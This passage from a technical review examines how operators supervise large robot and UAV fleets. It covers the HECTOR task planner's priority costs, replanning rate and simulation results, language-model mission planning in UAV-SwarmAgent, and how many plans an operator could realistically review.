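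The operator can enter a new mission by voice, as text or from a template. The software translates it into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and in what order. In the main tests, each mission required a delivery and then a survey, and no robot could start capturing moving targets until the survey was done. The planner can check whether a plan satisfies the formula, but if the software misinterprets the operator's words, the plan will satisfy the wrong formula. Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happens. Ramirez-Atencia and Camacho avoid the translation step by having the operator directly specify how two objectives relate in time, for example that one must happen before or during the other.

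A change of priority affects which partial plans the planner develops first. The planner gives each partial plan a cost, and part of that cost is

priority part = sum over all missions of (priority × steps still to do)

Suppose one partial plan leaves one step of mission 1 and three of mission 2, and another leaves three steps of mission 1 and one of mission 2. If both missions have a priority of 1, each plan has a cost of 4. If the operator raises the priority of mission 2 to 3, the first plan's cost becomes 10 and the second's becomes 6, so the planner continues with the second. A plan that completes every mission has no steps left, so this part of its cost is zero whatever the priorities. Priority therefore matters mainly when the planner cannot schedule every task at once, and it normally schedules only six at a time.

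The planner recalculates when the robots have finished more than half of the scheduled tasks, when the operator makes a request, or when a team cannot carry out its plan. Tasks already under way continue, which limits churning, but an urgent mission may have to wait for robots to finish their current tasks.

In the main simulation, 80 robots took three minutes to complete 32 tasks made up of 482 smaller jobs. The planner revised the plan 12 times, and each revision took 0.36 seconds on average and 0.87 seconds at most. At one point the operator requested a higher priority for one task but also assigned ten of the robots needed for that task to a different one. The software displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose between the two requests, and the operator chose the higher priority.

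Scheduling only six tasks at a time made the result only slightly worse. With 80 robots and 30 tasks, a version that scheduled every known task finished about two seconds sooner overall, but one of its calculations took almost seven minutes. Its average response time was 77 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for the standard version.

Wang and colleagues also simulated larger fleets in which robots failed at random. Each pair of figures below gives the results for failure probabilities of 5% and 10%.

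| Robots | Tasks | Period in which tasks arrived | Longest calculation | Total response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50 | 240 s | 0.82 s / 0.79 s | 378 s / 347 s |
| 150 | 80 | 400 s | 0.88 s / 0.90 s | 699 s / 788 s |
| 170 | 100 | 480 s | 1.48 s / 1.65 s | 923 s / 1,120 s |

Even with 170 robots, the bottleneck was the time the robots took to do the work, which was much longer than the computing time. The robots fell further behind as the number of tasks grew. The 120-robot fleet responded faster with more failures, which suggests that results vary considerably from one run to the next.

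The planner also sends spare robots with each team, much as some of Ramchurn's participants sent a second UAV. Raising the limit on team size from 1.1 to 2.0 times the minimum increased the average team from 17 robots to 32. The teams completed every task at both settings, so these tests don't show whether the extra robots helped.

A more realistic simulation involved 12 UAVs on a disaster-relief mission. The operator added a delivery of medical supplies, moved one UAV to another team, cancelled a delivery that was in the way of a rescue and extended a deadline. The UAVs completed all ten tasks.

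Wang and colleagues describe their simulations as "human-in-the-loop", and requests did arrive while the robots were working. But they report no participants, workload ratings or operator errors, and no comparison runs without requests. The tests show that the software can handle a request within a second or two, but *HECTOR* provides no data on whether a person watching 80 robots can tell which request to make.

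### Instructions in everyday language

Language models could save the operator from defining tasks one by one. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) turns one written sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire, into routes for up to five UAVs. A model that can interpret images marks points to inspect on an aerial map. The operator sees these points before the UAVs leave and could notice a mistake, but the system does not replan during flight.

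An ordinary algorithm, not the language model, assigns points to UAVs. It takes the points in order, starting with the farthest from the base, and gives each to the UAV whose round trip will stay shortest. In an early version, the language model wrote the code for this step, and one model changed the scale of the coordinates without warning, which shifted every route. The developers then replaced that code with a fixed program. The software also rejects points on buildings or vehicles if they lie in an evenly spaced horizontal or vertical row on the map, because the model probably made them up.

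In 255 simulated missions, the UAVs found the fire, crash or oil spill 244 times. Five of the 11 failures happened because the model placed no point near the incident. An attentive operator might have spotted the gap on the map, and correcting all five plans would have raised the success rate from 95.7% to 97.6%. In the other six failures, a UAV flew over the incident but its image software did not report it, so checking the plan would not have helped.

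No operator took part in these tests. The instructions were fixed sentences, and the developers had tuned the image software on the same maps. Sautenkov and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to study whether people catch errors in the proposed points.

For three UAVs, the software typically took 135 to 180 seconds in total to run, depending on the language model. This includes simulating the flight and analysing the images, so planning alone took less. If replanning took that long, a UAV flying at six metres per second would cover about a kilometre before the new plan was ready. The OPS-USERS planner is much faster, so a language model may be more useful for setting up tasks, with a faster algorithm reassigning them during the mission.

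The same tests show that adding UAVs can bring little benefit. Average flight time roughly followed the formula

flight time = 332 + 174 ÷ *N* seconds

where *N* is the number of UAVs. The 332 seconds are mostly the trip to the area and back, which every UAV has to make. By this formula, a second UAV saves 87 seconds and a fifth saves only about nine. In a mission with tasks spread around the base, more UAVs would probably help more.

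In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 participants with professional experience of drones or robots judged another language-model system by watching recordings of completed tasks. They preferred it to one of the alternatives in three categories of task, but its delays were a disadvantage in complex tasks with long sequences of actions. The participants did not approve or edit plans, so their preferences don't show whether they would have noticed a bad plan.

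About 15% of the work surveyed in *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) used language models to plan for several UAVs, compared with 39% for a single UAV.

### Reviewing plans for dozens of vehicles

An operator could not have reviewed every plan in the main *HECTOR* simulation, where the planner produced 12 plans in 180 seconds. Pilots in the Munich experiment took 16.7 seconds to fit one request into a plan for three UAVs, even with a ready-made proposal. At that pace, 12 reviews would take 200 seconds, longer than the whole mission. If reviews could take up no more than 40% of the operator's time, the operator could review only four plans.

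But the limit depends on the pace of the mission as well as the number of robots. The simulated robots worked in an area only 260 metres long and finished many tasks within half a minute. If distances and tasks were ten times as long, the planner would produce a plan every two and a half minutes, and reviewing them all would take about 11% of the operator's time. The planner recalculates after a set number of finished tasks, so a large fleet leads to more reviews when it finishes tasks faster.

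Replanning less often would leave more time to review each plan, but tasks would take longer to complete. When the *HECTOR* planner waited for six tasks to finish instead of two before replanning, its total computing time fell from 9.3 to 3.5 seconds, but average response time rose about 41%, from 34.0 to 47.8 seconds. (The paper gives the response times in milliseconds, evidently by mistake.) These response times don't include any time for a person to read the plan.

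The operator could also review teams instead of individual robots. The planner used about four teams per replan on average in one set of tests, so a team-level plan might be no harder to read than an OPS-USERS plan for four vehicles. But this would hide details such as a faulty camera on one robot, and the operator could move that robot to another team only after learning about the fault.

Another option is to ask the operator only about exceptions, as the *HECTOR* software did when two requests conflicted. This takes little time, but it detects only requests that the planner cannot carry out together. It would not have detected the forbidden attacks in Clare's 2010 experiment unless somebody had entered the prohibition as a constraint.

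The search-and-rescue experiment with 24 robots provides human data on a larger team, but its operators steered individual robots and did not approve task assignments for the whole team. Its results suggest that people can supervise a dozen robots each if they intervene selectively. The experiment did not measure how many errors people would catch if they approved every new plan, or how many they would miss if they saw only the exceptions.
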